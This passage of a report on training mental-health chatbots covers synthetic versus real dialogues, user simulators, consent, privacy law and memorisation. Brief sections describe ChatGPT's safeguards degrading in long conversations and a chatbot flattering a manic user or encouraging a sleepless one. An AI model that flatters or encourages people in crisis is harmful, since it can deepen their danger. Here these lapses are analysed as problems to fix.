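where *Y*<sub>t</sub> is the person's current distress, *X*<sub>t</sub> is what the supporter does next, and *Y*<sub>t+1</sub> is the distress in the person's following message. If the person would have calmed down whatever the supporter did, the result is zero. The team also corrected for the stage of the conversation, because people tend to feel better towards the end and supporters tend to behave differently there.

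The supporter's choice of strategy, such as asking a question or giving advice, provided 0.039 bits of information about the client's mood in the human-written ESConv dialogues, but 0.007 bits in dialogues by GPT-4o. Even the ESConv figure is small, since a person's mood depends on much besides the last message. The supporter's emotion was also less informative in every synthetic dataset than in ESConv. A model trained on synthetic dialogues could learn that clients usually calm down about halfway through without learning which replies calm them.

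Telling the generating model what was missing helped with only some of these differences. Gong's team produced 100 dialogues with an ordinary prompt and 100 with each of several prompts aimed at particular faults. A prompt describing a realistic recovery moved the first clearly positive message from 26% to 38% of the way through the dialogue, closer to ESConv's 56%. A prompt for replies and reactions that depended on each other raised the information from strategies only from 0.007 to 0.013 bits. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, did little better on this measure.

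ESConv is an imperfect standard for professional counselling, partly because its supporters talked about themselves in 12% of their turns, which professionals usually avoid. The demonstrations by human professionals also differed from ESConv in many ways, so a difference from ESConv doesn't prove that a dialogue is artificial.

The ten datasets include no expert-written dialogues, but an expert who writes both sides could easily make the client improve on schedule too. Steigerwald's team found a hint of a similar problem when real clients and counsellors matched each other's use of small words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, slightly more closely than invented ones did. Role-play helps only if the person playing the client reacts to the counsellor rather than just reciting the case.

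### How small errors build up

In GEMCo's training test, the model always continued a conversation that a human counsellor had conducted up to that point, whereas a chatbot in use has to continue from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for any system that learns by copying an expert. Suppose a model errs with probability *ε* per reply, measured on conversations that the expert has conducted, and each reply costs between 0 (good) and 1 (as bad as possible). If the expert's total cost over *T* replies is *J*\*, the model's total cost *J* satisfies

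$$J \le J^* + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 1%, the model gives on average at most 1 extra bad reply in a conversation of 10 replies, and at most 16 in a conversation of 40. The limit grows with the square of the conversation's length because a longer conversation has more chances for a first error and more later replies that the error can affect.

If any error ruined every later reply, a model with a 1% error rate would give an average of about seven bad replies in a 40-reply conversation. If each error affected only one reply, the average would be 0.4. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems errors do grow with the square of the sequence's length, so the general limit can't be improved without further assumptions.

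Ordinary conversations should usually go better than this worst case. Language models are trained on much more than the experts' dialogues, so they can still respond sensibly after one odd reply. Users also object when a chatbot misunderstands them, which gives it a chance to correct the mistake. This correction is less likely in sensitive conversations, because the user may welcome the error. If a chatbot tells someone in a manic episode that their business plan is brilliant, they will probably reply with more of the plan, and the model then generates its next reply from a conversation that contains its own praise and the user's excitement.

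If every earlier reply in an expert-written dialogue is good, the model doesn't learn how to respond when a user points out its mistake, for example by saying "but an hour ago you told me it was fine to stop." Experts can also write dialogues that begin with a chatbot's mistake, and developers can train the model only on the reply that corrects it. Conversation logs contain plenty of real mistakes for experts to correct.

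Ross and colleagues recommend letting the model act, asking the expert what they would have done at each point it reached, adding those answers to the training data, and repeating the process. In counselling, clinicians would write replies to conversations that the current model has conducted. Suppose the model's error rate in its own conversations is *ε*, and one error adds at most *u* to the total penalty when the expert takes over afterwards. The limit on the total penalty over *T* replies then falls to *uTε*. With *u* = 3 and an error rate of 1%, the limit over 40 replies is 1.2 instead of 16.

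### Long conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, the suicide hotline case described earlier, the first answer is right but a much later one breaks the safeguards. OpenAI also lists a separate problem, which is that ChatGPT may not recognise some kinds of distress as dangerous. If a user who hasn't slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock, ChatGPT might take this as play, ask curious questions and subtly encourage them. If it then continued from its own encouragement, one missed sign could lead to more bad replies.

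A build-up of errors would make a model's replies worse over a long conversation, but OpenAI hasn't shown that this causes the decline. The cause could also be a shortage of long training conversations, or the model losing track of important details among thousands of words. A developer could test this by placing the same worrying message after two equally long conversations, one with good earlier replies and one with the model's own lapses. If the model failed only after the lapses, length alone would not explain the failure.

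Even when every earlier reply was good, the risk in a new message can depend on something the user said much earlier. A request for help with a letter to one's children is ordinary, but it may be a sign of suicide risk if the user said twenty messages ago that their family would be better off without them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes to the model's policies and training that help it connect such messages. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so if "50%" is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

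Sometimes the warning signs appear in an earlier conversation. OpenAI therefore has a separate model write short factual notes, called safety summaries, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious risk. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which can affect replies in later conversations if they concern a person's risk. All these tests were internal and simulated dangerous situations, so they don't measure how often the model now responds safely to real users.

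Expert-written dialogues may lack conversations in which the important message comes late, because an expert paid by the hour has little reason to write thirty messages about a job application first. Real logs include those earlier messages, along with the distractions that make the important one easy to miss.

### When the public describes the symptoms

Users may also leave out information the model needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden, terrible headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

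Each participant read one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would at home, usually a search engine or a health website. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
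|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used their own sources were better at naming conditions and no worse at choosing an action. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that they scored 47% on naming conditions.

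Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, far less often than when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user supplied more later. Many participants also failed to use what the model had told them. The model typically suggested about two conditions and left the user to choose, and only a third of the suggestions were correct.

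Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

For training data, the most useful comparison is between the doctors' scenarios and what participants typed. An expert inventing a user's message is likely to stay closer to the scenario and include the decisive symptom, because the expert knows which one it is. Training on such messages gives a model few examples of asking for missing information. The doctors also added irrelevant details to their scenarios, which a hurried writer of training dialogues might leave out.

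The simulated users made the models look safer than they were. They also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario did not predict how well real people would do in it.

Work outside medicine has found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback, and those built on more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) finds a large gap for all kinds of simulators in coding and writing, and narrows it by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviours. According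 to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, models playing users tend to be predictable, cooperative and tidy, which makes them unlike a frightened person who changes the subject.

Bean's participants were not ill, and real symptoms might make people more careful or more confused. The experiment also ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are more knowledgeable and may ask better questions. Newer studies suggest that the way people present a problem still matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the chatbot recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was far more likely to shift, usually towards less urgent care, if friends or relatives had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide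 interval of 3.7 to 36.6).

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeats a study of this kind with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It compares exam-style questions, which require the model to pick a letter, with messages written as a patient might write them. The format changed how often the models appeared to fail, so a poor score on an exam-style test may partly reflect the format. The experiment used written messages in place of real patients, and nobody had to read the answer and decide what to do, so it can't show whether the gap Bean found between models and their users has closed.

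### Real conversations also differ from one another

Real conversations from another setting can resemble a service's own conversations less than invented ones do. Steigerwald's team compared its German counselling e-mails with two English collections, ESConv and the demonstrations by professionals. On a coarser version of the test for counsellors' acts, the invented e-mails, which imitated the service's own, diverged from the real ones by 0.020. ESConv diverged by 0.31, although real people wrote it, and the demonstrations by 0.27. The collections differ in language, medium and style of counselling, so the comparison doesn't show which matters most.

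Spoken and typed conversations differ even in basic structure. *NoteChat* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares medical collections in which online consultations average between 2 and 3.3 messages, while 87 dialogues that people wrote to represent full doctor's visits average 55 turns. Someone who types a question to a doctor's website puts most of the story into one message. In a consulting room, the doctor draws it out piece by piece, often saying "Right" or "Okay", which looks odd on a screen. This is one reason some medical projects rewrite transcripts before training on them, and one reason Therabot's developers got poor results from transcripts of therapy videos.

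A website's design can also change the data it collects. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions in 2025 on Symptomate, a free symptom checker where users could choose between a structured questionnaire and a chat with a language model. A questionnaire prompts people for facts they might not think to mention, whereas a chat also records their own wording. Because users chose the format, the two sets of records may also come from different kinds of people.

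Replacing a human professional with a chatbot changes what people say and what they should hear back. A counsellor who answers e-mails may take days to reply, can arrange a call and may remember the client. A chatbot answers in seconds, at any hour, and the user can reply at once. Some people may tell a machine things they would hide from a person, while others will say less because they don't expect it to understand.

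People's messages also depend on what they think the model can do. This may be one reason Meta's developers got better results from recent messages than from older ones. WildChat's conversations end in May 2024, so they show how people talked to models that are now several generations old. People who have since grown used to better models may write longer requests, assume the chatbot remembers them, or bring it problems they would once have kept to themselves.

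A service can check for such changes with GEMCo's method. It would sort this month's messages and last year's into the same categories, then test whether the two sets diverge more than random halves of last year's messages usually do. Only the counts have to leave the secure system, so outside researchers could help without reading any conversations. The service should count mentions of suicide and other rare dangers separately, because these mentions could double without visibly changing the overall score.

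## Consent, privacy and the law

A service can notice changes in people's messages only if it has kept them. A person who told a chatbot that they had stopped taking lithium may have allowed this months earlier by leaving a default setting unchanged. A client who texts the same news to an online therapist has accepted the platform's privacy policy, and a patient in a research study has signed a consent form after someone explained it. All three have agreed to something, but they differ in how much they knew, what they would have lost by refusing, and whether they can still withdraw the conversation.

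### What chatbot users agree to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train models on consumers' conversations with their chatbots. The table summarises OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. For Meta, it combines the company's description of its training data with Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) and a November 2025 article by PolitiFact.

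| Company | Personal accounts | How to stop it | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training is on by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat | Rating a reply can release the whole conversation for training |
| Anthropic | Users choose a setting | Turn the setting off or use an incognito chat | Models already trained keep what they learned, and flagged chats may train safety models |
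| Google | Chats train models while the Keep Activity setting is on | Turn off Keep Activity or use a temporary chat | Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
| Meta | Meta trains on conversations with its AI | No general opt-out, though in 2024 Brazil and Europe were exceptions | Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training only |

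In March 2025, Google described its setting, then called Gemini Apps Activity, as on by default for adults. Anthropic's arrangement is harder to classify. The company used to train on consumer chats only with explicit permission, but *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 to continue using Claude. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that if users allow training, the company may keep de-identified chats for up to five years.

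Rating an answer can override a user's earlier choice to keep their chats out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives a thumbs-down to a bad answer about suicide, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user sends feedback, Google can collect the last 24 hours of their chats to help interpret it. Probably few people who rate an answer while in distress know this.

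OpenAI loosened its rules for health conversations during 2026. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a separate space whose conversations would not train the company's foundation models. In July, OpenAI began letting people use connected medical records anywhere in ChatGPT. It promised in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) not to train on conversations that drew on those records, whatever the user's settings. By 19 November, OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* allowed training on conversations that refer to the records if the user's settings permit it, though still not on the records themselves. Training is on by default, so someone who connected their records in July has to turn it off to keep the protection they had then.

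King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared policies like these at six American developers: the four above plus Amazon and Microsoft. The Stanford University team coded 28 documents by hand, mainly against the principles of California's privacy law, and a second member checked each person's coding. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention training, so the team relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats, and only Microsoft described removing specific personal details, such as names and phone numbers, before training.

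AI developers usually don't train on business customers' conversations unless the customer opts in. A hospital that buys ChatGPT for its staff gets this protection by default, while a patient who uses ChatGPT at home has to opt out of training. King and colleagues point out that paying organisations therefore get privacy that ordinary users have to arrange for themselves.

The study covers companies' written policies, which may not match what they do. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes later research that also found that every major provider trains on chats by default. King told ABC News in September 2026 that outsiders still don't know what companies remove from chats before training.

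Agreeing to training can also matter in court. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge held that lawyer-client privilege did not protect conversations with Claude. Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains that one of his reasons was Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to train on chats and disclose them to third parties. Courts can also override a promise to delete. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) reports that in May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain all ChatGPT users' queries. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

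### Talkspace and Crisis Text Line

People expect more confidentiality from a therapist than from a chatbot. Talkspace, an American company, provides therapy mainly through text messages, so it has a written record of what clients and therapists tell each other. According to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court*, Talkspace's chief executive told investors that the company had collected 140 million messages containing 8 billion words. Talkspace used this data to help train a chatbot, which it released in June 2026.

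Talkspace clients accept a privacy policy that lets the company use their communications to develop new products. Residents of the European Union can opt out of some processing. Americans can ask Talkspace to delete their data, but in the policy the company advises anyone uncomfortable with its practices not to use the service. That choice is hard for someone whose employer or insurer offers therapy only through Talkspace.

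In a 2022 letter, Talkspace's chief legal officer assured three US senators that the company used treatment data strictly for therapeutic purposes. Talkspace could argue that a mental health chatbot serves a therapeutic purpose, but a client who read the letter at the time would probably not have guessed that this included training a chatbot.

Stored messages can also hurt clients in ways unrelated to AI. A nurse practitioner used Talkspace after losing her job late in pregnancy, then sued her former employer for discrimination. The employer's lawyers subpoenaed her records and obtained a transcript of everything she had typed to her therapist. Talkspace responded that it had not produced the transcript and that only the woman could have disclosed it. Even if that is right, the transcript was available only because the platform had kept her messages. A company that wants training data has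 a reason to keep every word, whereas a therapist in an office might write a few sentences about each session.

In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer people in crisis by text, had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had founded. Loris used them to develop software that helps customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity held a stake in Loris and hoped the business would help fund its work. The charity responded that it had removed identifying details and disclosed the arrangement in its terms of service, but within days it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

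People objected to the purpose of this sharing, though nobody showed that it had exposed a texter's identity. Someone who is thinking of killing themselves can't be expected to read long terms before asking for help, and even a careful reader might not foresee that their messages would help a company deal with annoyed customers. Far fewer people would probably have objected if the charity had used the same conversations to train its own volunteers.

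### Software that records therapy sessions

Therapists increasingly use software that records a session, transcribes it and drafts the clinical notes. Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes a client, a librarian in Arkansas, who told her therapist she wanted to research such a tool before agreeing to it. Halfway through the session, she realised an iPad was recording her. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but the client no longer trusted her and found someone else.

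Software companies differ in what they do with transcripts. Berries, which makes one of these tools, told NPR that it deletes audio immediately and doesn't train its models on sessions. SimplePractice, which provides billing and scheduling software for therapists, announced in 2026 that it would start keeping session transcripts by default. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that therapists objected over privacy and consent. SimplePractice told them that it de-identifies the transcripts in line with HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy. Once a transcript is de-identified this way, HIPAA doesn't restrict what the company does with it, including training models on it.

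Therapists may not have a free choice either. Some companies handle therapists' paperwork with insurers, who can demand their money back long after a session. Linda Michaels, a psychologist who campaigns against these companies' practices, argues in the podcast *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Stoller and Dayen, 2026) that they pressure therapists by tying protection against such demands to the use of their AI tools. The podcast's introduction also accuses therapy platforms in general of training AI on sessions, but when asked for evidence, Michaels named only Talkspace. There is stronger evidence of careless data sharing. The therapy platform BetterHelp had to pay back nearly $8 million to customers after sharing health information it had promised to keep private.

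### Research forms, payments and donations

In a clinical study, a researcher explains what the team will collect, who will see it and what could go wrong. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and patients can refuse to take part without affecting their care. In *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, Annie Gilbertson, who reported the Talkspace story, suggested that therapy apps could ask for consent in a similar way. But research consent forms can also be too vague. For example, a patient who agreed to "future research" in 2015 probably didn't imagine a chatbot that could repeat their words.

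Buying recordings from clients solves only part of the consent problem. Suppose an anonymous buyer offers clients $50 to upload a recorded therapy session, a sixth of the $300 in clinicians' time estimated earlier for one expert-written dialogue. The client knows about the sale and can refuse without losing treatment, but the therapist is also on the recording and may not have agreed. About a dozen US states require everyone in a private conversation to consent before anyone records it. The client also has nobody to ask for deletion if the buyer is anonymous, and the offer will tempt the people who most need $50. The same payment would be more defensible if it came from a named university that obtained the therapist's consent and explained how to withdraw.

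The clients in the GEMCo study donated their counselling e-mails, which avoids most of these problems. A chatbot company could ask for donations a few days after a difficult conversation, show the person exactly what it would use, and let them delete passages or change their mind before the next training run. The delay matters because someone in a manic episode may agree to something they would otherwise refuse. Researchers in emergency medicine similarly sometimes have to enrol an unconscious patient and ask for consent to continue once the patient recovers.

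Donors can consent only for themselves, but many people ask chatbots about someone else's health. If a woman donates a conversation about her brother's psychosis, she also discloses his diagnosis. Developers can remove details that identify the other person or exclude such conversations, but excluding all of them would lose the questions that relatives ask.

### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification usually starts with names, addresses and phone numbers, but a therapy conversation can identify someone without any of them. Suppose one adult in 100 has bipolar disorder, one in 50 is a teacher and one in 200 has lost a child. If these facts are independent, a city of a million adults contains about

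$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{100} \times \tfrac{1}{50} \times \tfrac{1}{200} = 1$$

person who fits all three. A stranger would still have to find that person, but a colleague or former husband might recognise them at once. Then every other line of the conversation tells the reader something new about someone they know.

Conversations also include the context around personal facts, which can reveal more than the facts alone. King and colleagues give the example that knowing someone contracted HIV by injecting drugs is more revealing than knowing only that they have it. They also cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the journalists identified at least one user from the material.

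A developer could change a person's job from teacher to nurse, but some identifying details matter clinically. If the person who stopped taking lithium is pregnant with twins, the twins make the person easier to recognise, and the pregnancy changes the advice they need. Removing both details protects the person but turns the conversation into a different medical case. The most unusual cases are the hardest to disguise, and they are often the ones most lacking in a developer's data.

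### What a model remembers

Training can also cause a model to reproduce its data. A model can easily predict a common sentence such as "I can't sleep" from thousands of others, but an unusual sentence can become probable only if the model learns that particular sentence. If a model gives each of a sentence's 12 tokens a probability of 0.1, it has a one in a trillion chance of generating the whole sentence. If repeated training raises each probability to 0.9, the chance rises to 0.9¹², or about 28%, each time a conversation reaches a point where the sentence would fit.

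In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and contact details. They generated large amounts of text, picked out the passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability, and checked them against the training data. Some of the recovered passages appeared in only one training document. Later work by Carlini and others found that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise more of the passages that appear often in the training data. Fine-tuning often runs through a small dataset several times, which increases the risk of memorisation.

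The masking described earlier gives some protection, because the model doesn't learn to predict the user's words. But it does learn to predict the counsellor's, and a good counsellor repeats what the client has said: "So since Daniel left, you've been sleeping in the car." The models that Qiu and Lan fine-tuned on real sessions produced clients' names. Cleaning therefore has to cover both sides of the conversation.

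Consent is hard to withdraw once a model has been trained on a conversation. A developer can easily delete the conversation from storage, but its effect on the model is spread over billions of weights that also reflect the rest of the training data. The only sure way to remove that effect is to retrain the model without the conversation. "Unlearning" methods try to remove it with less computation, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed all of it. Anthropic therefore promises to leave deleted chats out of future training but makes no such promise about models it has already trained.

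Cost is a better excuse for not retraining a large model than a small one. Retraining a frontier model to remove one person's data would be far too expensive, but the KokoroChat team trained its counselling models on four processors. A clinic with a model of that size could retrain it every few months without the data of people who had withdrawn. Regulators can also require companies to delete more than the data. According to King and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered three companies that trained AI on personal information to delete their algorithms as well.

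### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains a particular person's data and the other doesn't. A randomised training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

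Under this guarantee, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose a model trained without someone's conversations has a 1% chance of generating a certain sentence about them. With ε = 1, adding their conversations could raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus δ. With ε = 8, the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the guarantee alone provides little assurance.

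The allowance, δ, has to be tiny. If a dataset covers 10,000 people and δ is one in 10,000, a method that published one randomly chosen person's entire record would still satisfy the definition.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far each example can move the model's weights and then adding random noise. How well this protects a person depends on whether the guarantee covers each conversation separately or all of that person's conversations together. The Brazilians in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study supplied about 26 health conversations each. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each conversation would give such a person only ε = 26, which allows their data to change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 200 billion.

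Differential privacy makes models less accurate. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2 for each 1,024-token sequence, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Fine-tuning an existing model this way reduces accuracy less. In a sensitive domain, though, accuracy drops mainly on rare cases, because noise that hides one person's conversation also obscures a pattern that only 30 people share. Developers can also use a privately trained model to generate artificial user messages, then train on those instead of the real ones.

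Differential privacy applies to the trained model and leaves the original logs as they were. Employees, thieves and courts can still read those.

### The law in the United States

Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. The law covers healthcare providers, insurers, billing clearinghouses and the contractors that handle data for them. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) quotes a privacy lawyer saying that the United States has no general privacy law to cover everyone else. HIPAA therefore protects a blood test result in a hospital's system but not the copy a patient connects to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* states that the consumer service doesn't offer the contract HIPAA requires between a provider and its contractors. OpenAI sells clinicians separate products that support HIPAA compliance.

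A hospital or therapy platform that wants to train a commercial model generally needs either patients' written authorisation or de-identified data. HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify data. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 types of identifier, including names, most geographic details smaller than a state, and all dates more exact than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

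Safe Harbor is cheaper and easier to check, but it suits tables of diagnoses better than stories. A description of the bereaved teacher with bipolar disorder could pass, because occupation, diagnosis and bereavement aren't on its list of identifiers. Expert Determination is better for therapy transcripts because the expert can consider the whole story, though two experts might disagree about what counts as a "very small" risk of identification. HIPAA also gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, but only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record, so a transcript in a platform's database doesn't automatically qualify. Separate federal rules protect the records of many addiction programmes.

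States have filled some of the gaps:

- **Utah** has regulated mental health chatbots since May 2025. A company may not sell a user's messages or identifiable health information, or share them with third parties, outside narrow exceptions. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. The restriction targets transfers to others, so it doesn't clearly stop a company from training its own model.
- **Illinois** banned AI therapy in 2025. Licensed therapists may still use AI for notes and similar tasks, but if it records or transcribes a session, they must first tell the client in writing what it is for and obtain consent.
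- **Washington** requires consent to collect health data beyond what a service needs, and separate consent to share it. OpenAI's health notice acknowledges that this law and a similar one in Nevada may apply to what users provide. Whether a chatbot "needs" to train on its users' illnesses is open to argument.

California gives residents the right to see and delete their data and to limit how companies use sensitive information, but it doesn't forbid companies from collecting that information. When Gilbertson spoke to Hepburn in 2026, a California bill requiring platforms to obtain consent before recording therapy had not yet passed. A company that serves the whole country has to follow all these rules or treat people differently depending on where they live.

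### The law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal information regardless of who holds it, so it applies to a chatbot company as well as to a hospital. It treats health data as a special category that nobody may process without a specific justification, such as explicit consent or scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards.

Google's notice gives "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using European chats to improve its models. This basis requires a company to weigh its interests against the user's. It can be enough for ordinary personal data, but it isn't one of the justifications for using health data. The EU's highest court has interpreted health data broadly, holding in 2024 that it includes what customers enter when they order medicines from an online pharmacy. A company that trains on ordinary chats therefore has to either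 remove messages about medicines such as lithium or explain why they don't need explicit consent.

People can withdraw consent at any time, but processing done before then remains lawful. The model itself may still fall under the GDPR. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, the developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant, so memorisation can affect whether the GDPR applies.

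The European Commission proposed to loosen these rules in its "digital omnibus" of November 2025. Developers could rely on legitimate interests to train AI if people had an unconditional right to object. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. A new exception would cover health data that remained in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. That exception would help a company whose general logs contain some medical conversations, but not one that sets out to collect therapy transcripts. The proposal will change the GDPR only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

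From 2029, another EU law, the European Health Data Space Regulation, will let approved researchers and companies train algorithms on patients' records. They will have to work in a secure environment, and patients will be able to opt out. Patients will at least be told who may use their records and for what, though the chance to opt out is not consent in the GDPR's strict sense.

### Does refusing real data harm patients?

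People already confide in general chatbots. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that millions of people a week discuss mental health with chatbots that "were never built for it", and that they need a safe alternative. If developers refuse to train on real conversations, their models will have to learn from invented clients and will give worse replies to people who write in ways that experts don't expect. Anthropic makes a related case for using chats, which it expects to improve its detection of harmful content and reduce false alarms. On this view, protecting privacy can also harm people, and the harm is easy to overlook because nobody sees the reply that a better-trained model would have given.

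This is a good argument for using some real conversations, but a weaker one for taking them by default. Each week, about a million people have ChatGPT conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If 1% of them later agreed to donate one, OpenAI would receive about 10,000 conversations a week, which is plenty for learning how people express such thoughts. Small clinics have far fewer people to ask, but they can talk to their patients directly.

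Donors would be more likely than other users to have recovered and to trust the company, and they would not include people who had died. A developer could partly correct for this by comparing donated conversations with overall counts from the secure system and having experts write the kinds that are missing. But default collection is selective too. Marisa Cohen, a therapist in New York, told NPR that clients disclose differently when they feel that something else is listening. A company that breaks its promises may therefore end up with less candid users and worse data.

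Cohen's argument also assumes that training on therapy messages produces a safer chatbot. That is plausible, but Gilbertson told Hepburn in 2026 that she had seen no research testing this for Talkspace's model. Until a company publishes evidence of this, it is asking clients to give up some privacy for an unproven benefit.

### Duties to the people who write the dialogues

Replacing real conversations with expert-written ones moves some of the burden to the writers. A psychologist who writes 40 suicidal teenage characters in a month has to imagine each of them in detail. In a role-play, the person playing the client has to speak as one of these teenagers for an hour, and may have been suicidal at that age themselves.

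The harm to people who label such material is well documented. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, hired through the contractor Sama, had read graphic descriptions of child abuse, suicide and self-harm to help OpenAI build a safety filter. One worker described recurring visions of what he had read. The workers took home less than $2 an hour. Sama said it offered counselling, but workers said it was unhelpful and they had little time to use it. OpenAI said it took the workers' mental health seriously and had understood that they could refuse explicit content without penalty.

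Clinicians are better paid and have more training, but writing about suicide can still distress people who are familiar with it. A project should tell writers about the subjects before they sign up, let them decline a topic without losing pay, limit how many severe cases they handle in a day, and pay for the time they spend discussing the work with a supervisor. Role-players should be able to stop a scene immediately. KokoroChat's rule against role-players using their own real troubles protects their privacy as well as their state of mind, but they may still draw on their own lives without noticing. They should therefore be able to read their dialogues afterwards and remove anything too close to the truth.

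Writers also need to know how their work will be used. A counsellor who joins a role-play to practise may object to their dialogues being used to train a commercial product that competes with counsellors. The KokoroChat dialogues have already been translated and included in other teams' training sets. A contract can specify which uses the writer has agreed to and whether the project may publish their name.

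Clinicians who review real logs may read a message from someone who was about to kill themselves and not know whether the person is alive. If the message is recent, the project needs a way to pass it to the team responsible for emergencies. If it is months old, there may be nothing the clinician can do, and the project should warn clinicians of this before they start reviewing.

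## Evidence from medical models

Despite these restrictions, medical projects have trained models on hundreds of thousands of real exchanges between patients and doctors. They have also used answers that clinicians wrote for training and consultations that language models generated. Most projects tested only the finished model, so their results often show that a model improved but not which data source caused the improvement.

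### The first medical chatbots

Google's Med-PaLM learned from a few dozen expert-written answers. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to answer ordinary people's health questions and used the answers for prompt tuning. This method learns a short sequence of numbers to place before every question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Other clinicians judged answers to 140 questions. They rated 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers as agreeing with the scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% for the same model without the tuning and 92.9% for clinicians' answers. The tuning reduced the share of potentially harmful answers from 29.7% to 5.9%.

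But 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate material, compared with 16.1% before the tuning and 1.4% of the clinicians' answers. The examples seem to have made the model sound more careful without making it more accurate.

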